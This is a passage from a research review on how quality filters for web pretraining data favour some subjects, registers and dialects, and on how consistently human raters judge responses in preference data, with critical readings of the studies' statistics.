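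The 39 benchmarks aren't neutral either. They came from DataComp-LM's collection of tests, which may have helped its filter in the second column. The model in the second row also had an advantage in that column, because the team had used those benchmarks to choose its training text.

Selecting text to match a narrower target does more harm to scores on other tests. A model trained on text selected to match HellaSwag, the test about everyday scenes, scored 61.5 on that test but only 28.7 on MMLU, where guessing gives about 25. A model trained on text selected to match MMLU scored 53.0 on MMLU and 50.8 on HellaSwag. Selecting pages for their similarity to Wikipedia alone did not help, giving an average of 55.9 on the ten benchmarks, compared with 56.0 for unfiltered text.

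Filtering also appears more effective on some tests than on others. Compared with no filtering, selecting text to match the ten benchmarks reduced the computing needed for a given score by a factor of 10.4 on ARC-Easy but only 1.8 on WinoGrande, a test of understanding ordinary sentences. Mizrahi and colleagues suggest that selection helps most when the relevant knowledge is concentrated in certain documents. Nait Saada and colleagues ran most of their experiments on ARC-Easy, so their gains from strict filtering may be larger than they would be on most other tests.

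Researchers still use much the same tests. *Repetition over Diversity* (2026), a study of filters for German text, used German versions of MMLU, ARC, HellaSwag and two other benchmarks. For multiple-choice questions, the researchers checked which of the given answers had the highest probability under the model, so the model didn't have to write anything. A filter could make a model's prose duller or clumsier without lowering such a score. The Gaperon project's filter produced more fluent text but lower test scores, which suggests that writing quality and test scores don't always improve together.

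Benchmarks can also miss losses of knowledge. *FineVision* cites a 2024 finding that keeping only English image-text pairs raised models' scores on Western-centered tests but reduced their understanding of other cultures. Mizrahi and colleagues did not check whether the gains from better pretraining text last through post-training into the finished model.

### How the best filter changes with scale

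Even with fixed benchmarks, the value of a page depends on how much computing a developer has available. In Mizrahi and colleagues' experiments, the best share of text to keep rose from about 3% for small training runs to about 30% for runs with 1,000 times as much computing, though the 30% figure relies on extrapolation. Nait Saada and colleagues found no clear trend with their filters once they allowed for noise.

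In *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering*, Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto (2026) asked whether filtering is necessary at all when computing is plentiful. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and made five filtered versions, the strictest using DataComp-LM's filter. They then trained models of different sizes on each, often going through the data many times, and measured how well the models predicted three other collections of text, including FineWeb-Edu.

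Small models did better with most of the five filtered versions than with the unfiltered sample, but models with at least 330 million parameters eventually did best with the unfiltered sample. Large models could even benefit from documents whose words the researchers had shuffled, presumably because the words that appear together still carry some information. The strictest filter left only about 14 million tokens, which might have made the comparison unfair, but the unfiltered sample still gave better results when that filter's version had 100 million.

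Despite this result, developers still have reason to filter now. Mohri and colleagues estimate that training on all 240 trillion tokens of their version of Common Crawl would beat training on a moderately filtered version only at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, about 2,000 times their estimate for the largest current training runs. They extrapolated the 10³⁰ figure from samples of at most 10 billion tokens.

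They also expect some text to harm a model of any size, such as many pages that give the wrong capital of France. In a small check of web pages related to MMLU questions, pages that supported the correct answer were at least ten times as common as pages that contradicted it. A filter that could recognize false pages might therefore remain useful even when computing is no longer scarce. But an ordinary quality score is a poor guide to truth, since a false page can be as well organized and textbook-like as a true one.

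## Which writers and subjects quality filters remove

A quality filter can remove more of some groups' writing than others', even though it has no information about who wrote a page, because people in different places and occupations write about different subjects and in different styles. Researchers have tested this by running filters on text whose authors they know something about.

Quality filters can exclude text because of its subject, register or dialect. A filter that selects by subject might keep pages about science and drop pages about real estate. Register is the style that suits a situation, so an encyclopedia article and a chat message can report the same event in very different language. Dialect is the grammar and vocabulary of a community, whose members may use it on any subject. A student's article about a school dance might score low for any of these reasons, and the remedies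 differ. A developer could restore a missing subject by adding pages about it, but those pages might all be in the standard dialect.

### School newspapers in rich and poor areas

In *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?* (2022), Gururangan, Card and colleagues rebuilt GPT-3's quality filter from OpenAI's description, including an open copy of WebText in the reference set. They then scored 910,000 articles from the websites of 1,410 US high school newspapers and matched the schools to education records and census data.

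Newspapers from larger schools in wealthier, better-educated and more urban areas scored higher. Because these factors overlap, the researchers used a regression on 968 schools to estimate the effect of each with the others held constant. The table gives scores out of 100.

| Difference between two schools | Expected difference in average score |
|---|---|
| Entirely urban county instead of entirely rural | 6.9 points |
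| 50 percentage points more adults with a college degree | 3.0 points |
| Public instead of private | 1.5 points |
| Home values twice as high | 1.0 point |
| Twice as many students | 0.6 points |

Each effect is modest, but they add up. A school in an urban county where 70% of adults have a degree has an expected score about 12 points higher than a school in a rural county where 20% do and homes cost a quarter as much. Still, all the factors together explained only 14% of the variation between schools. The sample covered only schools that used one website template, and the data described each school and its area, not the students who wrote the articles.

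The regression did not include the articles' subjects. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion articles, subject made a much bigger difference. Compared with articles about food, those entirely about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher, and those about sports scored 25 points higher. Words such as "I" and "you" lowered the score by 5 points, while doubling an article's length raised it by 9. If students at wealthy urban schools write longer articles with more politics in them, some of the 12-point gap comes from subject and length rather than the students' dialect. The study is good evidence that the filter gives poor rural schools lower scores, but it doesn't establish the cause.

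These preferences would be easier to defend if high scores also went with other kinds of merit. Gururangan and colleagues compared the scores with three outside standards and found little connection:

- Scores for 9,900 articles from news outlets with a good record for accuracy did not differ significantly from scores for 7,700 articles from outlets with a poor one.
- Among 12,100 essays from an English proficiency exam, the filter's scores had a correlation of only 0.12 with the graders' scores. The exam question mattered far more. Essays about advertising scored 69 points higher than essays about traveling in a group.
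- Among books that had won a Pulitzer Prize, poetry and plays scored lower than fiction and nonfiction. They even scored lower than amateur fan fiction.

OpenAI trained the filter to recognize text like its reference set, so it had no reason to reward accuracy or literary merit.

### Subjects that filters favor and drop

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) used a much larger and more varied sample of 10.3 million websites with an "about" page. From these pages, they extracted each site's subject, its location and the roles its owner claimed, such as designer or mother. They then took another page from each site and ran ten filters on it, six for quality and four for detecting English.

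For filters that give a score, the researchers considered keeping only the top 10% of pages and, separately, removing only the bottom 10%. A filter that ignored subject would keep about 10% of the pages on every subject in the first case and remove about 10% in the second. The table shows the subjects with the most extreme rates for the four classifiers with reference sets.

| Reference set | Kept most often | Removed most often |
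|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia, books and pages linked from Reddit | News and media (27%) | Homes (21%) |
| Pages linked from Reddit | News and media (32%) | Real estate (20%) |
| Pages that Wikipedia cites | News and media (28%) | Blogs (21%) |
| Wikipedia | Research and universities (26%) | Cleaning and other services (22%) |

Filters that favor some subjects also favor some occupations. When the reference set was pages linked from Reddit, 43% of game developers' pages scored in the top 10%, and 31% of home inspectors' pages scored in the bottom 10%. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations generally scored slightly lower. But a country's wealth had no significant relationship with its scores, and individuals' pages scored slightly higher than organizations' pages, which the researchers had not expected. In a regression on the quality classifiers' scores, many subjects had stronger effects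 than location or whether the page belonged to an individual.

Filters also differ in which subjects they remove. Three of the four classifiers rated blogs poorly, but a widely used set of rules about length, repetition and common words removed only 19% of them, one of the lowest rates for any subject, compared with 47% for women's fashion. Two filters based on Wikipedia (a classifier and a measure of how predictable a page's wording is) ranked subjects with a correlation of only 0.38.

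Filters based on a language model's grades also favor some subjects over others. *QuRating* (2024) applied such a filter to the same websites. Selecting pages that required expertise favored research, law and technology, although the filter kept different groups at slightly more even rates than the filters in *AboutMe* did.

Penedo and colleagues compared 50,000 pages from FineWeb with 50,000 from FineWeb-Edu, the filtered version. Education and teaching grew the most as a share of pages, along with history, culture and politics. The shares of business, finance, law, entertainment, travel and real estate shrank. *CuraWeb* (2026) later found that science made up 19% of FineWeb-Edu's documents and health another 18%. Most of this shift is to be expected from a filter for educational value. But the filter for expertise favored law, whose share shrank in FineWeb-Edu, so how a subject fares depends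 on which definition of quality a developer chooses.

### Registers that score low

Some of the filters' apparent preferences for subjects are preferences for a way of writing. Several filters often removed pages from online shops and fashion sites. Lucy and colleagues found that these pages contained many product names and specifications but little continuous prose. The original pages had probably relied on pictures. Prize-winning poems and plays also score low more because of their form than their subject.

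Developers who judge filters by benchmark scores have a reason to prefer some registers. *Register Always Matters* (2025) compared small models trained on web text from one register or several combined. Opinion writing raised benchmark scores. Scores fell when online discussions or spoken language replaced some of the opinion writing, how-to guides and informational text. This supports removing conversation if the benchmarks measure everything the developer wants, but people mostly use chatbots by conversing with them.

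### Dialect and language

African American Language is a variety of English that many, but not all, African Americans speak. It has its own grammatical rules, such as using "be" for habitual actions ("He be driving"). In *Data Caricatures*, Deas, Vente and colleagues (2025) tested how 16 quality, toxicity and language filters score it. They used an existing classifier to find equal numbers of web pages in this variety and in what they call White Mainstream English, each classified with at least 80% probability. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the mainstream pages higher scores. Two of the three exceptions had Wikipedia in their reference sets, even though Wikipedia is mostly written in mainstream English.

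This is weaker evidence about dialect than it seems, because the classifier made many mistakes. Deas and colleagues had three native speakers with training in linguistics check texts that the classifier had found in C4, another web dataset. The speakers found features of African American Language in only 23% of the texts that the classifier had given a probability above 90%. Many of the misclassified texts were lists of search terms or of artists' names, such as Lil Wayne. If the pages in the filter test were similar, some filters may have scored them low for being keyword lists, which a filter ought to remove. These pages were also about a third shorter on average than the mainstream pages, and length alone affects many filters' scores.

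In a second test, the researchers compared three kinds of text in African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored transcribed conversations above both tweets and hip-hop lyrics, and 12 scored tweets above lyrics. Since all three are in the same broad variety of English, these differences probably come from register and subject. But the test included no conversations, tweets or lyrics in mainstream English, so it could not measure the effect of dialect. A better test would change only the dialect of a page, much as Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz changed only the style when they rewrote pages to resemble Wikipedia.

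The same classifier labeled 0.03% of FineWeb's documents as African American Language but 0.0009% of FineWeb-Edu's, about a thirtieth of the share. The drop reflects the formality of the writing as well as its dialect, because a filter for educational value removes most informal writing in any dialect.

Programs that detect English can exclude writers before a quality filter runs. In *AboutMe*, one of these programs was 2.4 times as likely to remove a page from a site in Eastern Asia as one from Northern Europe. Some Asian pages mixed English with another language, and others contained local names that the program mistook for a foreign language. All four programs that the study tested scored Asian pages lowest, even after the researchers adjusted for subject and length.

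*Adapting English Quality Classifiers for Multilingual LLM Pretraining Data Selection* (2026) reports that filters for other languages derived from English ones worked as well as filters built for each language and showed no bias toward English-centered content. But the scores shifted for languages outside the filters' training data, so one fixed threshold could be too strict for some of these languages and too lenient for others.

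### Pages that mention particular groups

Many developers also filter out hate speech and sexual content. These are not quality filters, but they too affect which people appear in the training data. The C4 dataset's developers removed every page that contained a word from a blocklist. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (2021) found that the blocklist was more likely to remove documents that mentioned identities such as "lesbian" and "gay" than documents that mentioned other identities.

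The newest audit, *Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026), covers two word lists, two classifiers and three guardrails, which are models that check a chatbot's inputs and outputs for harmful content. It uses sentences that mention a gender or a place of origin, taken from about 103,000 web documents. C4's word list flagged 77% of the sentences about transgender people and 49% of those about cisgender people (people who are not transgender). It flagged 61% of the sentences about women and 47% of those about men. All three guardrails showed the same pattern. But the other word list, a list of slurs, flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender ones (3.5% compared with 5.7%), and the two classifiers showed little difference between the two groups.

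The researchers say they calculated these percentages only for sentences that at least one filter had flagged, so they are not removal rates for ordinary text. If filters flagged 10% of all sentences about one group and 1% of those about another, the two groups could still have identical percentages in such a sample. The figures also don't quite fit the researchers' description. If every sentence in the sample had at least one flag, the four filters' rates for cisgender mentions should add up to at least 100%, but they add up to only 77%. The audit shows that C4's word list and the guardrails react differently to different groups, but not how much more text they remove about one group than another.

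Two annotators also reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those a filter had flagged. Stranisci and colleagues deliberately included many sentences on which the filters disagreed, so the filters' error rate on typical text may be lower. The annotators' kappa was 0.46, and their reasons sometimes conflicted. They wanted to remove 41 sentences for treating sex workers as commodities but keep 22 others so that sex workers would remain visible in the data. A more accurate filter would not settle which of these sentences the data should contain.

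### Whether the skew reaches the model

Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, tested whether the features of a filtered dataset reappear in text written by a model trained on it. They trained a small classifier to recognize whether a passage came from FineWeb-Edu, DataComp-LM's filtered data or RefinedWeb, another web dataset. It was right 89.8% of the time, compared with 33% for guessing. They then generated passages with three language models, each trained on one of these datasets. For 89.2% of these passages, the same classifier correctly identified the dataset the model was trained on.

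So models reproduce recognizable features of their training data, but these features need not involve social groups. Mansour and Heckel called them "biases" in an earlier version of the paper and changed the word to "fingerprints" to avoid suggesting that they had measured bias about race or gender. Some of the features are formatting. When they removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting from two other datasets, a classifier's accuracy in telling the datasets apart fell from 87% to 72%.

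More direct evidence comes from the FineWeb-Edu project, in which Penedo and colleagues trained models of the same size on FineWeb and FineWeb-Edu and measured their perplexity on many kinds of text. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely tokens a model is choosing among at each step, so a lower figure means better prediction. The last column shows the FineWeb-Edu model's perplexity divided by the FineWeb model's.

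| Test text | FineWeb model | FineWeb-Edu model | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wikipedia articles on mathematics | 12.7 | 9.9 | 0.78 |
| Wikipedia articles on arts and entertainment | 13.7 | 19.0 | 1.39 |
| Reddit posts | 23.8 | 29.9 | 1.25 |
| Tweets in white-aligned English | 98.5 | 192.4 | 1.95 |
| Tweets in African American-aligned English | 246.9 | 575.1 | 2.33 |

These figures help to separate the effects of subject, register and dialect. The Wikipedia articles share a register but differ in subject, and filtering improved prediction for mathematics while making it worse for entertainment. The two groups of tweets have similar registers but differ in dialect. Filtering roughly doubled perplexity even for white-aligned tweets, so most of the damage came from losing informal text in general. On the logarithmic scale that developers use in training, the increase shared by both groups makes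 up about four fifths of the total increase for African American-aligned tweets. The remaining fifth may be due to dialect, though the two groups may also differ in subject.

The educational filter widened an existing gap in perplexity between African American-aligned and white-aligned tweets. For the FineWeb model, trained without that filter, perplexity was 2.5 times as high on African American-aligned tweets. For the FineWeb-Edu model, trained with it, perplexity was 3.0 times as high.

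Strict filtering doesn't always make a model worse at predicting varied text. Mansour and Heckel tested small models on Paloma, a collection that includes social media, code and academic writing. Perplexity (lower is better) was 54.3 after training on FineWeb, 66.3 after FineWeb-Edu and 42.2 after DataComp-LM's filtered data. An equal mixture of seven datasets did best, at 41.2. Developers can therefore combine sources to avoid some of the narrowness of a single filter.

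A model that predicts a dialect poorly may misunderstand people who write in it, but perplexity does not measure that directly. Post-training could reduce or worsen the problem. Stranisci and colleagues cite 2021 work by Albert Xu and others showing that filtering by identity terms can make a model perform worse for the people those terms describe. For quality filters, there is much stronger evidence that skewed data affects prediction than that it harms users of a finished chatbot.

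### When removing text is reasonable

Unfiltered web text also has skews, many of them created by advertisers. Mansour and Heckel found far fewer advertisements in datasets made with machine-learning filters than in those made only with simpler rules. In FineWeb, the names of religions often appeared with words from dating advertisements, as in "jewish singles." FineWeb-Edu had fewer such associations, although "woman" still appeared disproportionately with words such as "pregnancy" and "family," and "man" with "war" and "king."

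Repeated training on strictly filtered text worked well with DataComp-LM's data, and it also helps in languages with less text. In *Repetition over Diversity*, German models trained this way did better on benchmarks than models trained once on a larger, less filtered dataset.

A language model's trouble predicting removed text doesn't show that the text was bad, because models also have trouble predicting dialects they have seldom encountered, as the tweets show. *Fine PT-PT Web* (2026), which presents a dataset of European Portuguese, reports that models had more trouble predicting the pages its quality rules removed, and takes this as confirmation that the pages were poor. But the pages removed for repetition were the easiest to predict, so predictable text isn't necessarily good either.

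Being left out is not always a loss, since some website owners would rather not have their work in a training set, as Lucy and colleagues note. Deas and colleagues warn that simply adding more African American Language could spread caricatures of it. Of the C4 texts in which their annotators found features of the dialect, they judged 51% unlikely to have been written by a native speaker, including posts by companies imitating it. But the annotators hardly agreed on which texts were appropriate for a model to generate (kappa 0.19) or which reinforced stereotypes (kappa −0.02), so a filter trained on their majority vote would have had little shared judgment to learn from.

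Developers can at least choose the mix of subjects and registers themselves. *Organize the Web* (2025) sorted pages into 576 combinations of topic and format, set how much text to take from each, and then ran a quality filter separately within each one. The filter compares a page only with others of the same topic and format, so higher scores for science pages can't push out other subjects. *CuraWeb* reports that its quality thresholds hardly changed the mix of subjects. Its developers deliberately added more pages on science, health, and jobs and education in a separate step.

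Neither approach prevents bias against dialects, because a filter can still score standard English higher within every category. Averaging several filters won't help if they all have this bias, just as averaging raters doesn't remove a bias they share. Developers would need to test their filters on comparable texts in different dialects, and set thresholds or add text based on the results.

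## How consistent the raters behind preference data are

After pretraining, developers adjust a model using preference data, which consists of raters' choices between responses. How much the model can learn from these choices depends on how often raters agree with one another and with their own earlier choices.

### What a preference rater does

Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2022) describes how paid workers chatted with a model about any task they liked. At each turn they saw two responses, chose the more helpful and honest one, and continued from there. In other conversations they tried to provoke harmful answers and chose the more harmful response.

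Anthropic mostly let the workers decide what "helpful" and "harmful" meant. It did not expect them to check many facts, and they often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. The workers also marked how strong each preference was. Anthropic dropped the weakest preferences and gave the rest equal weight, regardless of strength.

OpenAI hired about 40 contractors to help train InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT, according to *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). The contractors ranked between four and nine responses to each request. A ranking of nine responses yields 36 pairwise comparisons, all based on one person's reading of a single request. Most of the requests came from OpenAI's customers, so the contractors had to guess what those users wanted.

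The table shows the agreement rates the two companies reported. The last column converts them to kappa, assuming raters had two options and chose each equally often.

| Raters compared | Agreement | Approximate kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Two InstructGPT contractors who produced training data | 72.6% | 0.45 |
| Two InstructGPT contractors who did not | 77.3% | 0.55 |
| An Anthropic researcher and a crowdworker | about 63% | 0.26 |

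OpenAI called the agreement rates among its raters quite high, while Anthropic called its own poor. OpenAI had screened the contractors who produced its training data, partly for their ability to spot harmful text. A second group of OpenAI contractors, who did not produce training data, was not screened. They agreed with one another slightly more often than the screened group did, so there is no sign that screening increased agreement.

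In an earlier OpenAI project, *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020), taking the majority choice of three raters increased agreement with OpenAI's researchers from 72% to 77%. This is about the gain that independent errors would produce. If each rater independently picks the generally preferred summary 83% of the time, two raters agree on 0.83² + 0.17² = 72% of pairs, and a majority of three agrees with another rater on 78%.

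Agreement also depended on how hard the comparison was. The researchers agreed with one another on about 65% of the hardest pairs and 80% of the easiest. They agreed about 95% of the time on pairs they had discussed, but discussion can increase agreement without improving judgment, as it can among peer reviewers.

Asking for a single overall preference makes raters weigh qualities such as helpfulness and safety against each other, and they may weigh them differently. In *Safe RLHF* (2023), crowdworkers agreed 61.7% of the time on which response was better overall. They agreed more often when asked separately which response was more helpful (69.0%) and which was safer (66.5%).

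### Experts and crowdworkers on the same comparisons

Many preference datasets can't be used to study disagreement because they contain only one rater's choice per comparison or only a combined label. MultiPref is an exception, with four raters for each of its 10,461 comparisons, according to *ResponseRank* (2025), which uses the dataset to train reward models. For each comparison, two raters are experts with a graduate degree in a relevant field, and two are ordinary crowdworkers.

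*Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) found that the two experts judging the same comparison in MultiPref disagreed 50.1% of the time. This rate is not directly comparable with the earlier ones because MultiPref's raters could also declare a tie, and it counts as a disagreement when one expert declares a tie and the other picks a winner. About 26% of the answers are ties, and the second response won 1.78 times as often as the first. Raters who answered at random in these proportions would agree about 36% of the time, so the experts' kappa is roughly 0.2.

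That estimate is close to the kappa of 0.27 that *Diverging Preferences* (2024) reports for all four raters in MultiPref, using a version that counts large disagreements more heavily than small ones. For HelpSteer2, another preference dataset, the figure is 0.39. In 24% of HelpSteer2's pairs, raters disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had more than a slight preference.

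Jha also compared the experts with the crowdworkers. To avoid breaking ties within a group, the main analysis used only the 2,885 comparisons on which the two experts agreed with each other and the two crowdworkers agreed with each other. The two groups gave different answers on 23.6% of these and named opposite winners on 9.2%.

Chance alone could produce a rate like the 9.2% Jha found, so the figure does not prove that experts and crowdworkers have different standards. Suppose all four raters come from the same population, there are no ties, and each rater picks the generally preferred response 80% of the time. If we split them into two pairs, both pairs will be unanimous on 46% of comparisons, and they will pick opposite winners on 11% of those. A better test would be whether an expert agrees more often with another expert than with a crowdworker.

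The rate also depends on how a researcher treats split pairs. If every split counts as a tie, the winners are opposite on 2.5% of all 10,461 comparisons, which is the same 265 or so comparisons as before divided by a larger total. If every split goes to the first response, the rate is 29.8%, but that rule itself creates most of the reversals.

### Why the ranking of models did not change

The responses in MultiPref came from six models. Jha ranked the models by win rate, using the experts' labels and then the crowdworkers', and got the same order both times, even under the rule that reversed the winner in 29.8% of comparisons. Each model was in thousands of comparisons, some of which were reversed in its favor and others against it, so the reversals mostly canceled out.

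Switching from experts to crowdworkers changed the models' win rates by between −2.1 and +2.8 percentage points, with a standard deviation of 1.9. If each model took part in about 3,500 comparisons, chance alone would produce a standard deviation of about one point, so some of the change probably reflects a real difference between the groups.

Two neighboring models in the ranking change places if the lower one gains on the higher one by more than the gap between them. Jha estimates that the difference between two models' shifts has a standard deviation of 2.6 points. The gaps between neighbors were 11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points. Only the pair separated by 0.8 points was very close, and it had a 38% chance of changing places but did not.

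A ranking with more models is at greater risk because fitting more models into the same range leaves smaller gaps between them. Jha calculated this risk for models spaced evenly across the range of win rates in MultiPref.

| Number of models | Gap between neighbors | Chance that a given pair of neighbors swaps | Chance that the order changes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 6% | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 20% | 86% |
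| 20 | 1.1 points | 34% | 99.97% |

These percentages are rough. When Jha resampled the real comparisons, the order of the six models changed in 28% of the samples. Jha treats this match with the formula as support for the larger rankings, but it seems to be a coincidence. The real models were not evenly spaced, and the same formula gives a chance of about 60% with their actual gaps. The conclusion that crowded rankings are less stable doesn't depend on the match.

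Jha expects the choice of raters to affect reward training more than it affects models' average scores, because reward training uses the label on each comparison. Jha did not test this. Random reversals would still partly cancel out, since a reward model learns from thousands of comparisons, but consistent differences between groups of raters would not. For example, if crowdworkers preferred longer answers than experts did, a reward model trained on the crowdworkers' labels could learn that preference.

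### The same rater on another day

Researchers rarely ask preference raters to judge the same comparison twice, so there is little evidence on how settled their opinions are.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), a study of chatbots that remember things about their users, tested rater consistency. Participants compared pairs of responses to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. In each pair, one response drew on notes about the participant's life and preferences, and the other did not. Participants could rate one response as much better or slightly better, or rate the two as about the same. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of the pairs again without seeing their earlier choices.

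| Original preference | Same response preferred again | Rate |
|---|---|---|
| Much better | 34 of 46 | 73.9% |
| Slightly better | 17 of 29 | 58.6% |
| All | 51 of 75 | 68.0% |

Raters who switched to "about the same" also counted as inconsistent, so not every changed answer was a reversal. The sample is also small. Even if we treat the comparisons as independent, the 95% confidence intervals run from about 60% to 84% for strong preferences and from 41% to 74% for slight ones. Strong preferences are plausibly more stable, but this test alone can't establish that.

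The researchers then tested their reward model only on the 291 strong preferences among the 673 comparisons in which a participant had preferred one response. This should make the labels more repeatable, but it also removes many close comparisons, so the results are weaker evidence of how well the model handles them.

Because each participant judged responses to their own questions, the study can't show how much of the disagreement between people is stable. *Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (2026) compared raters both with each other and with their own earlier ratings, but they rated how similar two responses were, not which was better. When raters saw a pair again after a long delay, with the responses in reverse order, they never changed their score by more than one point on a five-point scale. Alpha between different raters was only 0.33 for similarity of meaning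 and 0.61 for similarity of form. This looks more like pattern noise than occasion noise, although a one-point change can matter if most scores are close together.

### Answers that may not express a preference

A rater has to choose even when neither response seems better. In *Position*, Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) argue that developers have worked hard on how to combine raters' answers without first checking that those answers express preferences.

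Their argument draws on decades of survey research. In 1964, the political scientist Philip Converse found that people who answered the same political question months apart often gave nearly unrelated answers. Many apparently had no opinion but answered anyway. Psychologists later showed that people often form preferences while answering, so the wording of a question can change their answers. Ghafouri and colleagues apply these ideas to preference data and distinguish four types of response.

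| Type | What happens | Suggested treatment |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | The rater has no preference but answers anyway | Exclude the answer or give it less weight |
| Constructed preference | The rater forms a view on the spot, based on whatever stands out | Improve the question and interpret the answer cautiously |
| Measurement artifact | The rater misunderstands the task, or the task fails to capture the rater's view | Fix the task or screen raters |
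| Genuine preference | The rater has a real view, though it may not be firm | Train on it and represent differences between raters |

One proposal is to check whether a rater gives consistent answers when an item is repeated later, reworded without changing its meaning, or shown with the responses in a different order. Developers can also check whether a rater's answers to related items fit together. These checks can't detect every problem. For example, two raters can both be perfectly consistent even if one always takes "helpful" to mean informative and the other always takes it to mean emotionally supportive.

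Ghafouri and colleagues tried some of these checks on two existing datasets. In PRISM, a collection of conversations with chatbots, they found 44 cases in which someone had rated the same response to the same prompt at least 15 points apart on a 100-point scale. One person gave the same reply to "Hello" scores of 10, 50 and 100. They classified 25 of the 44 cases as non-attitudes, 14 as constructed preferences, four as measurement artifacts and one as a genuine but unsettled preference.

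The researchers selected the 44 cases for being inconsistent, so these counts don't mean that most preference data reflects no preferences. The classification also depends partly on how they defined the categories. They called a case a non-attitude if the content gave no plausible basis for a preference, so inconsistent ratings of a greeting were almost certain to be classified that way.

The other dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are. For three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording, 70.8% of the paired ratings were within 15 points of each other, and 16.7% were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version.

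When Ghafouri and colleagues removed the most inconsistent raters, the majority verdict on harmfulness changed for 18.6% of requests. The more consistent half of the raters gave harm scores 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The second group's scores were therefore systematically lower as well as less consistent, and treating all raters equally made the requests look less harmful than the consistent raters thought they were.

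But the consistent raters may not have been better judges. Someone who rates almost every request near 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so part of the link between consistency and high scores may come from the scale. Removing any large group of raters would also flip some close majorities, so the 18.6% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how many verdicts would flip if the same number were removed at random. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering or reweighting raters this way would produce a better reward model.

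The researchers also accept that an unstable answer can be informative. Someone who prefers one response in 75% of contexts has a weak preference, and a developer can reasonably train on it. They object to treating that answer like one that has no preference behind it or one that follows the wording of the question. Inattention doesn't seem to explain all of the inconsistency, because raters who passed attention checks still gave inconsistent answers. Checking every item would be expensive, but the researchers suggest that repeating a small share would be useful.

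### Professional writers and other experts

Studies of skilled raters give little evidence that experts with enough time agree much more than other raters do. This suggests that low agreement does not come mainly from careless or unqualified raters.

For *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?* (2025), Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu recruited nine professional writers through the mailing lists of leading US creative writing programs. Three writers ranked each set of three passages, a language model's draft and two edited versions, and the researchers combined their rankings into a majority ranking. The researchers compared the writers' choices with the scores of a reward model trained on edits by professionals, but did not report how often the writers agreed with one another.

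When the reward model gave two passages nearly equal scores, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time. This rose to 80% when the scores differed by more than three points on a ten-point scale. If the writers judged independently, two of them must have agreed on at least about 68% of the pairs with large differences. For pairs with nearly equal scores, the minimum is only about 50%, though the writers may have agreed more often for reasons the scores didn't reflect.

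An earlier study by the same researchers, *Can AI writing be salvaged?* (2024), did measure agreement among professional writers. It reports a Kendall's W of 0.505, a measure of agreement between rankings that runs from 0 to 1, and calls this moderate. But W is usually well above 0 even when people rank at random. With m raters, the average correlation between two of their rankings is

(mW − 1) / (m − 1)

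With three writers per set, a W of 0.505 corresponds to an average correlation of (3 × 0.505 − 1) / 2 = 0.26. The average for journal reviewers was 0.34, and the median for readers in the 1961 essay study was 0.31. The passages in the 2024 study were versions of a response to the same instruction, so they may have been harder to rank than essays by students of widely varying ability.

Experts in other occupations don't agree much more. *GDPval* (Patwardhan, Dias and colleagues, 2025) describes an OpenAI test of models on professional work such as legal documents and sales forecasts. The professionals who wrote the tasks averaged 14 years of experience. Experts from the same occupations then compared the models' work with a human professional's, without being told which was which, and spent an average of over an hour on each comparison.

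The experts' agreement was 70.8%, but this is not the share of identical verdicts. Patwardhan and colleagues scored each verdict as 1 if the expert preferred the model's work, 0 if the expert preferred the human's and 0.5 for a tie, then calculated

agreement = 1 − |difference between the two scores|

When one expert declares a tie and another picks a winner, the pair counts as half an agreement. If any pairs split this way, fewer than 70.8% gave identical verdicts. Even with the half credit, experts who took an hour agreed about as often as OpenAI's InstructGPT contractors had in 2022, although the experts were judging much more complex work.

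Agreement was highest for the weaker models. Patwardhan and colleagues point out that these models' work is easier to tell apart from a professional's. Chance agreement is also higher when one side usually wins. If experts prefer the human's work 80% of the time, they would agree 68% of the time by chance.

Experts can also change their minds. In *Why Expert Alignment Is Hard* (Lin, Hirota and colleagues, 2026), nine experts in language technology and the IT industry scored business proposals for qualities such as technical validity and innovativeness, then scored some of them again about three months later. Only 37.5% of the scores stayed the same, while 37.5% rose by one point and 25% fell by one point. The paper doesn't give the number of scores, and these percentages would fit a sample as small as eight, so they don't show how often experts' scores change.

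Lin and colleagues also asked the experts to write down their criteria, then adjusted a small language model to imitate each expert. Adding the written criteria to information about the expert's background made the imitation less accurate for seven of the nine experts. The experts may rely on knowledge they can't easily put into words. They also wrote the criteria after scoring the proposals, so their explanations may not match how they decided. The small model may also have been bad at using written criteria.

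### Whether expertise raises agreement

Hiring experts does not reliably raise agreement. On the news summaries that Narayanan analyzed, the experts agreed more than the crowdworkers only after seeing one another's scores. In the Norwegian grant data, specialists disagreed more than other reviewers.

The question raters answer can make a larger difference to how much they agree. In *What Users Cannot See* (2026), two experts judged 60 replies to people seeking emotional support. Their agreement (kappa) was 0.80 on how much a reply soothed the person and 0.69 on how much it reframed the problem, but only 0.40 on how much it endorsed the person's view.

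Expertise seems to change what raters look for. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report* (2026), alpha between crowd and expert ratings of summaries was 0.02 for coherence, 0.06 for relevance, −0.35 for consistency and −0.39 for fluency. Some of the disagreement comes from how the raters used the scale. The crowd's most common score was 4 for every criterion, while the experts' varied. But this difference wouldn't explain why the two panels' average coherence scores were almost uncorrelated in Narayanan's analysis.

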